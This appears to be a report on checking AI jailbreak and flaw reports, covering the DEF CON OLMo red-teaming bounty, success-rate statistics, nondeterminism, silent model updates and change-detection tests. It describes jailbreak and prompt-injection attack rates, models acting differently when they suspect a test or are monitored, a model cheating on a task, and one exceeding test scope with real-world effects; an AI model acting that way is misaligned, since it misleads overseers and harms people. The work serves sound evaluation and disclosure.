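*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an event at the hacking conference DEF CON in August 2024 that required outsiders to provide statistical evidence of flaws. Over two days, 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports. A panel from the institute and its partner, the UL Research Institutes, acted as the vendor and awarded $7,400 from a $10,000 prize pool.

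Participants in DEF CON's generative AI red-teaming challenge had to find behaviour that contradicted OLMo's model card or that the card should have mentioned. The card described what the model should and shouldn't do, and the organisers had deliberately made its claims unachievable. One claim was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. A single bad answer doesn't contradict a claim like that, so participants needed evidence of how often the model failed.

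The panel judged reports on significance, evidence and consistency. AI Village, which hosted the event, explains these terms in its *Rubric*. A significant report described a violation that warranted changing the model or its card. For evidence, the panel wanted to know how the participant had chosen and altered the prompts, and how many there were. For consistency, a participant who contradicted a published test faced a higher standard of proof than one who tested something new. Independent experts were available to mediate disputes, according to AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*.

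The event's software logged every prompt and output, so participants couldn't make OLMo look worse by showing only the failures. Spot checks of the logs also exposed several reports whose arguments didn't match the data. CERT/CC has no such log when a reporter has tested a product from her own account.

The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review, usually because they gave a single example of a known kind of failure. During the first day, it introduced two award tiers, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. It then reviewed all the reports again and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks, according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*.

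Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks of this kind, so the panel stopped giving $50 awards for them. A jailbreak could still earn $500 if it demonstrated a more general failure. AI Village explained that if a system behaves properly 99% of the time, finding a failure takes only 100 guesses on average.

McGregor and colleagues follow two participants. The first, a security engineer, submitted single-prompt jailbreaks and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. The $50 tier encouraged him, but he was frustrated again when it closed to jailbreaks. After several conversations with the panel, he produced more systematic evidence and won two $500 awards, plus $1,000 for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 in all.

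The second participant, a policy researcher, focused more on the model card than on the model itself. The card was so broad that it seemed to endorse using OLMo for legal advice, although other documentation, which the participants hadn't seen, ruled this out. He showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it false. Colin Shea-Blymyer's account for CSET appears to describe the same case. He asked OLMo about laws that didn't exist, and it summarised them. He submitted eight prompts, with statistics on how often each succeeded. The panel asked for 20 in total, so he wrote 12 more, and he won the prize for the best single submission. The panel changed the card to warn against relying on the model for professional advice.

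If someone had drawn 20 such prompts at random and all of them had worked, applying the rule for runs of failures in reverse would put the success rate for prompts of that kind above 86%. But Shea-Blymyer wrote the prompts himself and revised some of them, so they were not a random sample. They were still good evidence that the problem went beyond one lucky prompt, which was enough to justify a warning.

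Grading was a weak point. The software gave participants no way to label outputs by hand, and McGregor and colleagues found its automated scoring "more confusing than useful". On the second day, the organisers required submissions in English because the judges had struggled to grade answers in Japanese and Korean. The panel also discovered that it had connected OLMo's safety filter in a way that was more permissive than expected. This made jailbreaks easier, so the results apply to that setup.

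The event was an encouraging sign of what reporters can learn to do, but they had a lot of help from the panel, which gave them one-to-one feedback on site. McGregor and colleagues doubt that the event would have succeeded without that feedback. A coordinator that corresponds with reporters through a web form should expect fewer of them to reach the same standard.

### When one success is enough

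One objection to the panel's stricter rule for jailbreaks is that an attacker needs only one success. If a prompt produces usable nerve agent instructions 1% of the time, a script that sends it 299 times has a 95% chance of getting them. A coordinator that dismissed this prompt as an isolated failure would overlook a real danger. Chouldechova and colleagues, who are strict about comparing success rates, accept that testers often only want to prove that a behaviour can occur, which doesn't require a rate.

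A flaw that appears only rarely is more dangerous if the attacker can tell when an attempt has succeeded. An attacker trying to extract a password can test each answer until one works, but one who gets three different versions of a chemical recipe may not know which is right. The vendor may also notice hundreds of similar requests and block the account. These obstacles vary from case to case, so a coordinator can't assume that they will stop an attacker.

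A better rule would base the required rate on the severity of the harm. OpenAI's 2026 programme partly does this, applying the 50% minimum to prompt injection but asking only for "plausible and material harm", with no set rate, for other potentially harmful actions by its agents. The 50% figure is hard to justify by risk, because if 1,000 people's agents read a web page where an attacker has planted text, an attack that works 10% of the time still hijacks about 100 of them. The threshold makes more sense as a way to limit how many reports OpenAI has to review and pay for.

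Bounties for the most severe harms can require even more. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten of its biological and chemical safety questions. A prompt that worked on each question 80% of the time, independently, would be extremely dangerous, but it would clear all ten in one pass only about 11% of the time. OpenAI could reasonably reserve its top prize for a more reliable prompt, and it allowed for smaller awards for partial successes. But it would be a mistake to use the conditions for a prize to decide whether a flaw deserves attention.

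A coordinator doesn't pay bounties, so it can keep these decisions separate. For the nerve agent prompt, one genuine output that a chemist considers dangerous should be enough reason to alert the vendor. The analyst can then run the 299 trials to check whether the rate is likely above 1%. For a chatbot that is sometimes rude, she might run five trials and drop the case if none produces a rude reply, since a flaw that appears half the time would almost certainly have shown up.

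## Why the same prompt gives different answers

The 299 trials measure the reporter's jailbreak only if the analyst runs them under the reporter's conditions. Some conditions vary by chance between trials, such as the random draw of each token, and running more trials averages them out. Other conditions differ between the reporter and the analyst, and more trials don't remove the difference. If the jailbreak works only on accounts with a long history, 299 failures from a new account show that it rarely works on that account, but not whether it works on the reporter's. The analyst therefore needs to know whether she can remove, record or only average over each source of variation.

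### Random sampling

The software draws tokens with a pseudo-random number generator, which turns a starting number, called the seed, into a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers, so the same seed gives the same draws. An analyst can set the seed on an open-weight model, and some vendors accept one through their programming interface. Chat websites and apps generally don't let users set it.

A fixed seed helps show that a transcript is genuine, because other people can try to regenerate it. But a fixed seed is useless for measuring a success rate, because 20 trials with the same seed amount to one trial repeated 20 times. To measure the rate, the analyst should vary the seed, keep the temperature that ordinary users get, and average the results.

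*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports tests of 876 harmful prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, under 20 combinations of seed and temperature. The model refused 83% of the time overall, but for 32% of the prompts (27% with a different automated grader), the outcome changed at least once between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. A reporter and an analyst who each ran one of those prompts once could honestly disagree about what the model does. Among runs at the same temperature, the share of prompts with a changed outcome rose from about 5% at the lowest temperature to 24% at the highest.

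### Differences that remain at temperature zero

Hosted models give varying answers even at a temperature of zero, with no random draw, because of rounding in the token scores. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

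A model's token scores come from an enormous number of additions, and on a shared server their order can depend on other people's requests:

1. The server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch. Heavier traffic makes larger batches.
2. With a large batch, there is enough work for each processor core to do whole sums by itself. With a small batch some cores would be idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and then combine the parts.
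3. Splitting a sum changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding and shifts the token scores slightly.
4. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the shift can reverse their order, and the software picks a different token.
5. The new token becomes part of the text, so everything after it may differ too.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a reversal. In one run, the model gave the word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, which put "have" slightly ahead.

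In September 2025, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that they got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", and the answers differed further after that.

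The researchers then rewrote the model's basic operations so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the size of the batch. This change made all 1,000 answers identical, but it also slows the model down. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 seconds after the researchers improved one component.

Yuan and colleagues attributed the variation to unpredictable scheduling of work on the processor. Thinking Machines disputes this, because repeating the same multiplication on the same data gives an identical result every time. If batch size is the main cause instead, an analyst with her own copy of a model can remove the variation by sending one request at a time, with the same hardware and software.

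She can't do this with a hosted model, because she neither sees nor controls the traffic. Setting a seed doesn't help either, since it fixes only the random draws, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that across thousands of requests to OpenAI's API with fixed seeds, the outputs still diverged occasionally, at a small number of token positions.

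Rare differences matter more when the text is long. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so a small early difference can grow along the way. Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. For Llama 3.1 8B, which isn't a reasoning model, it was about 2 points. Doing the calculations with 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits, removed the variation on that test for both models.

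For most jailbreak reports, rounding is probably a smaller problem than sampling, and repeated trials average over both. Yuan and colleagues recommend many runs at a temperature above zero where computing power allows. Spreading the trials over several hours or days would also be sensible, so that they don't all run under the same load. The main danger is assuming that temperature zero guarantees the same answer every time. Even at that setting, a hosted model may refuse a prompt on Monday and answer it on Tuesday without any change by the vendor.

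*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem" and describes LLM-42, a system that enforces it only for the requests that need it, so the overhead depends on how many do. A vendor could offer such a mode for a coordinator's tests without slowing down its other customers. The coordinator's own results would then be repeatable, but the tests might not recreate an answer that the reporter got in the ordinary mode.

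### What else the model receives

Most of the hidden inputs to a hosted product differ between people, not between trials, so averaging doesn't remove them.

| Hidden input | How it can change the answer | What an outside analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Sets the model's role and limits | Use the programming interface with her own system prompt, though this tests a different product |
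| Memory and personal settings | Add details from a user's past conversations or preferences | Turn them off, and ask the reporter to do the same |
| Search results | Bring in web pages that change from day to day | Turn search off, or save the pages that the answer cites |
| Location | May change the language, features or rules | Record it, and test from the same country if possible |
| Account type | Free, paid and business users may get different models or filters | Use the same type as the reporter |
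| Routing | May send some requests to a faster model and others to a slower one | Record the model's name if the product shows it, and otherwise average |

The easiest way to test whether memory affects the result is to ask the reporter to rerun her prompt with memory off. If the jailbreak still works, the analyst can disregard the reporter's history. If it no longer works across a fair number of trials, the memory may be part of the flaw, and the analyst would need to know what it contained.

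Routing is harder to handle. Suppose a jailbreak works 40% of the time on a product's fast model and never on its slow one. A reporter whose free account always gets the fast model will measure 40%, while an analyst whose paid account gets it for a quarter of requests will measure 10%. Both figures are right for the accounts used. Rewording the prompt could also change which model receives it, so an apparent effect of wording may be due to routing.

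An open-weight model's answers can also depend on which company hosts it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that identical models have performed differently from one provider to another. Possible reasons include differences in the template that wraps the user's message and in quantisation, which stores the model's parameters with fewer digits to save memory. A report about an open-weight model should therefore name the provider as well as the model.

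### Filters before and after the model

The filters that screen requests and answers add to the variation. Even a perfectly consistent output filter will give different results from trial to trial, because the answers it checks vary.

Filters can make a common failure of the model look like a rare failure of the product. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request in 30% of trials and the output filter catches 90% of those answers. Users then see the harmful answer in 3% of trials. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, an analyst would need 9 trials without the filter but 99 with it. The filter makes the product safer but leaves the model's weakness in place, so an attacker who gets past the filter would see the harmful answer in 30% of trials.

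Professional testers sometimes use models without the safeguards that the public version has. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the test ran without the cyber safeguards that the company deploys with its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. This is strong evidence about the model, but a coordinator couldn't assume the same rate for a product with the safeguards on.

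An analyst outside the vendor usually can't turn a filter off, but she can record whether she saw a refusal in the model's usual style, a standard error message, or an answer that disappeared partway through. These are clues to which part of the product stopped the request, but they aren't proof, because a vendor can make a filter's message look like a refusal from the model.

### Wording, formatting and earlier messages

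Language models can be sensitive to details that a person would ignore. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of test questions, such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation between parts of a question. The accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats.

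That result is old, and it came from tests in which the model completed a fixed template, but small additions can still have large effects on recent models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a task that tempted Claude Fable 5.2 to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with the sentence "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author calls the work tentative, and it covers only one task. If the result holds up, an analyst can't assume that a change of wording that has little effect on one version will have little effect on the next.

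A prompt can change by accident on its way to the coordinator. An email program may replace straight quotation marks with curly ones, and a web form may remove line breaks. Unicode can encode "é" in two ways that look the same on screen but can reach a model as different tokens. The reporter can avoid these changes by attaching the prompt as a plain-text file. Once the analyst has run the exact text, she can vary it deliberately to find out how much the wording matters.

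Conversations with several messages are much harder to repeat, because the model's own earlier replies are part of its input. Suppose one of the model's replies to the reporter introduces a character called Marta, and the reporter's third message asks what Marta would do next. When the analyst sends the same messages, the model may introduce someone called Paul instead, or no character at all. The third message then makes no sense, and the model may reply with a request for clarification.

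These differences accumulate. If a jailbreak takes five messages and the model's reply goes the right way 80% of the time at each step, the whole conversation succeeds only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). An analyst has three ways to test it:

- She can resend the reporter's messages word for word. This is easy to repeat, but it will probably underestimate what an attacker who adapts could do.
- She can adapt her messages to the model's replies. This is closer to a real attack but harder for anyone else to repeat.
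- She can copy the conversation up to the last message, including the model's original replies, and have the model generate only the final answer again.

Developers already use something like the last method. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes taking recorded conversations from a recent product, keeping the start of each, and having a new model continue from there. An outside analyst can do the same if the API accepts a conversation she has put together. Chat websites generally don't let users edit the model's replies.

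Replaying only the last step gives a cleaner measurement, but it tests a narrower claim. If the final answer is harmful in 90% of replays, but only 10% of conversations reach that step, the whole jailbreak works 9% of the time. A coordinator that published the 90% figure without explaining this would greatly overstate the danger.

### When the model suspects a test

Even if the analyst matches all these conditions, the model may behave differently because her conversation looks like a test. AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems easy to oversee are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

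A model can suspect it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. In Anthropic's own audits, 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 showed signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice the model made, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. These figures come from cheema (2026), who complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

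A model may refuse a jailbreak more often when its reasoning treats the prompt as a possible test. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, ran 55 harmful prompts 500 times each on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model that shows its reasoning. The model refused 35% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, and 80% of the time when it mentioned that the user might be testing its safety.

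Suspicion may not have caused all of this difference. A blatantly harmful prompt could make the model both more likely to mention a test and more likely to refuse. When each prompt counts equally, regardless of how often it led the model to mention a test, the refusal rates are 39% and 74%, so the mix of prompts explains some of the difference but probably not most of it. The researchers also chose the prompts that led the model to mention tests most often, so the figures don't represent harmful prompts in general.

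Adding a cue to the prompt gives better evidence of cause and effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tested four models in six languages and found that telling a model it was in a safety test raised refusals of harmful prompts in every case. The increase was 3.5 times as large for harmful prompts as for harmless ones, so the models had not simply become more cautious overall.

Other results point the other way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how AI agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation shifted its results in one direction, and telling it an incorrect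 purpose shifted them in the other. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on behaviour mixed. It cites one study of open-weight models in which mentioning a test had little causal effect, and another study in which it made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often.

A coordinator checking a jailbreak should probably give more weight to the studies of refusals, because refusal is the behaviour a jailbreak tries to overcome. These studies suggest that a retest is more likely to miss a real jailbreak than to overstate how well it works. An analyst's conversation may well look like a test, since it often consists of a bare harmful request from a new account with no history. Suppose a jailbreak works 30% of the time in ordinary use but only 5% of the time when the model classifies the conversation as a test, which happens in nine out of ten of the analyst's trials. She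 would measure a success rate of about 7.5%, and there would be about a one in five chance that her first 20 trials all failed. At the ordinary rate of 30%, that chance would be less than one in 1,000.

If the analyst sees the behaviour, test awareness is no reason to doubt that it can occur. If she doesn't see it, she should say that her upper limit on how often it occurs applies to her test and may not apply to ordinary use. She can reduce this problem by keeping the reporter's whole conversation, not just the harmful request, and by not mentioning that she is testing.

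Where a model shows its reasoning, a coordinator can also compare the trials in which that reasoning mentions a test with those in which it doesn't. But a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that they were being monitored. The vendor's private records of real conversations are better evidence, but OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see them.

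### What a report needs to record

The analyst can match the reporter's conditions only if the report describes them. A good record for the chatbot that gave nerve agent instructions as dialogue for a play might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | Every message and reply in a plain-text file, with a link to the conversation and any files or web pages it used |
| Settings | Search off; temperature and seed not visible to the user |
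| Access route | The vendor's website, with the model's name exactly as displayed |
| Account state | Paid account in Germany, memory on, no custom instructions |
| Time | 14 November 2026, 09:10 to 11:40 UTC, with a time for each trial |
| Attempts | 25 other wordings, tried once each, all failed; then 12 successes in 40 new conversations with the final wording |
| Grading rule | A success is an answer with at least one specific production step; two people read every answer |

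The row on attempts should separate the search for a working prompt from the trials that tested it. Transcripts of the failures are also useful because they may show whether the model refused or a filter blocked the attempt. For an open-weight model the reporter ran herself, the record should also include the exact model file, software version, hardware, number format and batch size. An analyst who has these details and the seed has a good chance of reproducing the output token for token.

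Few reporters will have all this, especially if they came across the flaw by accident. Many can still supply most of it by running the prompt again in ten or twenty new conversations and noting the conditions each time. They won't know the system prompt, the routing or the filters, and should mark these as unknown. The vendor may be able to look up these details from a conversation link, or from the identifier that some programming interfaces attach to each request. The coordinator should ask for the record as soon as the report arrives, while the product is still likely to be the version the reporter used.

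## When the model changes while the report is being checked

The setuptools advisory could list the affected versions, and a developer can check which one she has. A report that a flaw affects "ChatGPT" doesn't identify a version, because OpenAI replaces the model behind that name several times a year.

### What the "affected version" is

A report can identify a hosted model at several levels:

| What the report names | Example | What can change under the same name |
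|---|---|---|
| Product | ChatGPT | Everything |
| Alias, a name the vendor can point to a newer model | gemini-flash-latest | The model, often with each release |
| Snapshot | gpt-5-2025-08-07 | Everything around the model, though the vendor says the model itself won't change |
| Surrounding layers | System prompt, filters, serving software | Anything, usually with no public version number |

A model's name doesn't always show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or is an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot.

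Vendors' promises also differ. Anthropic says the weights behind a model ID stay the same for as long as the ID exists, but the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic can change. If a stable model starts to behave differently, Anthropic considers an update to this infrastructure the most likely cause. Google says only that its stable models "usually don't change". It switches its "latest" aliases to the new model with every release, and gives two weeks' notice by email if the change could break customers' software.

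OpenAI's *Changelog* shows how often the model behind an alias can change. The name chat-latest points to the newest model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI updated it on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. The gaps were 43, 62 and 48 days. A 45-day embargo starting on a random day between the first and last of those dates would have had an almost nine in ten chance of including an update.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine vendors on what they disclose about changes to their models. All nine offered versioned names, but only five documented a snapshot that users could pin, and only two published which snapshot each alias currently points to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one described in the vendor's safety documents.

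Snapshots also expire. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews. However, its own table lists three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anthropic promises at least 60 days in *Model deprecations*. Most of these periods are longer than a standard embargo, but the Unicode case took 180 days. OpenAI also makes an exception for safety, so it could withdraw a snapshot early because of the flaw that a coordinator is checking.

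*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) gives some evidence on how well audit results hold up under these rules. Facchini tested four models in September 2025 for bias in deciding which startups to fund, and tried to repeat the test a year later. The vendors had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth still had the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Facchini uses "product drift" for cases where a name stops referring to the same model, and "version drift" for cases where the model is nominally the same but the vendor serves it differently.

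An advisory should therefore describe the affected version by stating how the coordinator accessed the model, the exact name shown and the test dates. Readers can't check these details against an installed version number, as they could for setuptools, but they can at least see what the coordinator tested and when.

### How earlier changes came to light

Chen, Zaharia and Zou documented this problem early, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, partly because it had become less likely to follow a prompt asking it to reason step by step. Those models are long gone, but the method still works. The researchers could detect the change because they had results from before it.

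In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had recognised the problem from user feedback and internal monitoring, and it changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day. Someone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT on the Saturday, the Monday morning and the Wednesday could have tested three different configurations under the same name. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. The model had generally done well in automated tests, although some expert testers had felt that it was slightly off.

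OpenAI found that problem within days, but Anthropic took weeks to find the three infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers later that year. Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one bug from 5 August to 4 September and another from 26 August to 5 September. The company opened its investigation in early September, about four weeks after the first bug appeared, and credited detailed reports from users with helping to isolate the faults. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. A flaw that occurred only on those requests would have looked like a rare flaw in the model, then vanished when Anthropic repaired the servers, with no change to the weights.

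A 2026 case is more worrying for anyone who plans to retest through a programming interface. In March, users began to complain that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, and told users that it had.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour.
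- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers, which made the code worse.

None of these changes affected the API, so an analyst who tested the same models there would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic could not reproduce the complaints at first, even though it had the code and the model. Two unrelated experiments had hidden the idle-session bug from its staff, and finding the cause took more than a week. The company undid the last of the three changes on 20 April, 47 days after it made the first.

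Vendors announce some changes. Three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how they encoded images. It kept the model names but recorded the fix in its changelog and advised customers to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* also record a change to the style of GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May. An analyst whose retest fails should check pages like these first, although a vendor may have good reason not to publicise a new filter against a jailbreak.

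### Why more trials can't explain a failed retest

If the analyst's retest fails, the flaw may still be there but appear too rarely for her to have seen it. Or the vendor may have removed it, or it may never have existed because the reporter faked the transcript or misjudged the output. More trials help if the flaw is rare, but they can't distinguish a removed flaw from one that never existed, since every trial would fail in either case.

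Suppose that before testing, the analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the flaw is still present at a rate of 5%, a 30% chance that the vendor has removed it and a 20% chance that it never existed. She runs 59 trials, and all of them fail. If the flaw were still present, this would happen about 5% of the time. If it were absent for either reason, it would always happen. Updating her estimates with Bayes' rule gives:

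| Explanation | Before the trials | After 59 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Still present at 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Removed by the vendor | 30% | 57% |
| Never existed | 20% | 38% |

The trials have almost ruled out that the model still has a flaw that occurs at that rate. But removal of the flaw is still one and a half times as likely as a false report, as it was before the test. More failed trials would not change that ratio, because they are equally likely under both explanations.

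If the vendor quietly removed a real flaw, the reporter deserves credit, and other vendors' models may still have the same flaw. If the report was false, a coordinator that published it would wrongly accuse the vendor.

### Evidence that can separate the explanations

A retained snapshot is the most direct evidence. If the jailbreak works on the old snapshot but not on the current model, the flaw was real and something has changed since. If it fails on both, the result is less clear, because the vendor may have put a new filter in front of the old snapshot too. OpenAI still offers two GPT-4o snapshots from 2024 and plans to shut them down on 14 January 2027. Until then, an analyst could try Time Bandit on them, which might help explain the mitigation, since CERT/CC's note did not. However, she would be testing the model without ChatGPT's search function and possibly without its filters.

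*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) recommends that vendors in general let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period and give some assurance that they will do both.

Without a snapshot of the model, the coordinator needs evidence from before the change, and the easiest time to collect it is the day the report arrives. An analyst who sees the behaviour that day knows the report is not a fabrication, even if the model later changes. CERT/CC analysts usually judge credibility first and may never run a test, which makes sense for software that won't change during triage. For a hosted model, analysts should run a short test before doing most of the triage. Even then, the model may already have changed if the reporter spent weeks trying to reach the vendor first.

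Careful logs help when nobody ran such a test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends that testers securely keep timestamps, system identifiers, outputs and scoring records, and show them to authorised reviewers. A coordinator can compare the timestamps with the vendor's changelog. For example, if an image-based attack on GPT-6 Sol worked on 24 September 2026 and failed on 26 September, the repair to the image encoder would be a likely cause. However, a timestamp can't prove that a transcript is genuine.

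When an analyst can't reproduce a reported problem, the vendor can often settle the matter by finding the original conversation in its records and checking what it has changed since. A useful confirmation would say which part of the system changed and when, because a reply that the problem "no longer occurs" repeats the analyst's result but doesn't explain it.

### Testing whether it is still the same model

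Researchers have developed statistical tests that look for a change without the vendor's help. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two collections of answers to the same prompts, such as answers from the same interface in May and June. The test works roughly as follows:

1. For each prompt, measure how similar the May answers are to one another, by counting the positions at which two answers have the same character or token. Do the same for the June answers.
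2. Measure how similar the May answers are to the June answers.
3. Calculate the distance between the two collections:

   *D* = (similarity within May) + (similarity within June) − 2 × (similarity between May and June)

4. Shuffle all the answers, divide them at random into two new collections and recalculate *D*. Repeat this many times to see how large *D* gets by chance.

If answers from the same month match at 30% of positions and answers from different months match at only 20%, *D* is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the model hasn't changed, all three similarities should be about equal, so *D* should be close to zero.

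With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration, such as quantisation, about three quarters of the time. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's open-weight Llama models and found that 11 gave answers measurably different from those produced by the published weights. Each check cost less than $1.

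Changes are easier to detect in open-weight models, because an analyst can download the original and generate reference answers at any time. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, also compare a service with an authentic local copy, using queries that a dishonest provider would find hard to recognise as a test. For a closed model, the only available reference is earlier answers from the vendor's own service, so a coordinator that begins sampling when a report arrives can't detect a change that happened the week before.

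A coordinator would therefore need to sample major models continuously, which newer methods have made cheap. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" as a prompt and request one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Almost any change to the model's weights shifts these probabilities slightly. The researchers monitored 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. At the prices of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. But only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many vendors' models, return token probabilities.

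A later method, B3IT, needs only the model's text output. It looks for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied to come first, so that even at temperature zero the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the model breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues used B3IT to monitor 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The changelog of one provider, Together AI, confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one.

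Some of these methods may not work on the models that matter most to a coordinator. OpenAI doesn't let users of GPT-6 Astra set the temperature or see token probabilities, which rules out the first method and probably B3IT. The test by Gao and colleagues would still work because it needs only ordinary answers, but it is less sensitive to small changes. B3IT's prompts also suit only one model and may stop being useful once it changes, whereas *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a fixed set that a tester can keep using across model changes and vendors.

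A positive result shows that something changed, but not what, since new hardware or serving software can cause one just as a new model can. A negative result has a more serious limit, because the test covers only the prompts sampled. For that reason, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test by Gao and colleagues on unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that passing it doesn't certify that a service is faithful. A vendor that responds to a jailbreak report by adding a filter for chemistry questions may not alter the reply to "x". A coordinator would need some reference prompts close to the reported subject, and even those might not trigger the new filter.

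Still, the results together can suggest what the vendor changed. If the reported jailbreak worked on Monday but never works on Friday, and answers to ordinary prompts look the same on both days, the vendor more likely added a filter than retrained the model. That difference matters when deciding whether the flaw is fixed.

### Checking a fix

To show that a fix worked, the analyst has to compare success rates before and after it. If the rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of trials she needs on each version is approximately

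*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a difference when nothing has changed to 5%. The 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a drop from 10% to 2%, the formula gives about 134 trials, and a slightly more careful version gives 138, so she should plan for about 140 on each version. The same careful version gives these figures for other cases:

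| Rate before | Rate after | Trials on each version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | about 20 |
| 30% | 10% | about 60 |
| 10% | 2% | about 140 |
| 10% | 5% | about 435 |
| 1% | 0.2% | about 1,460 |

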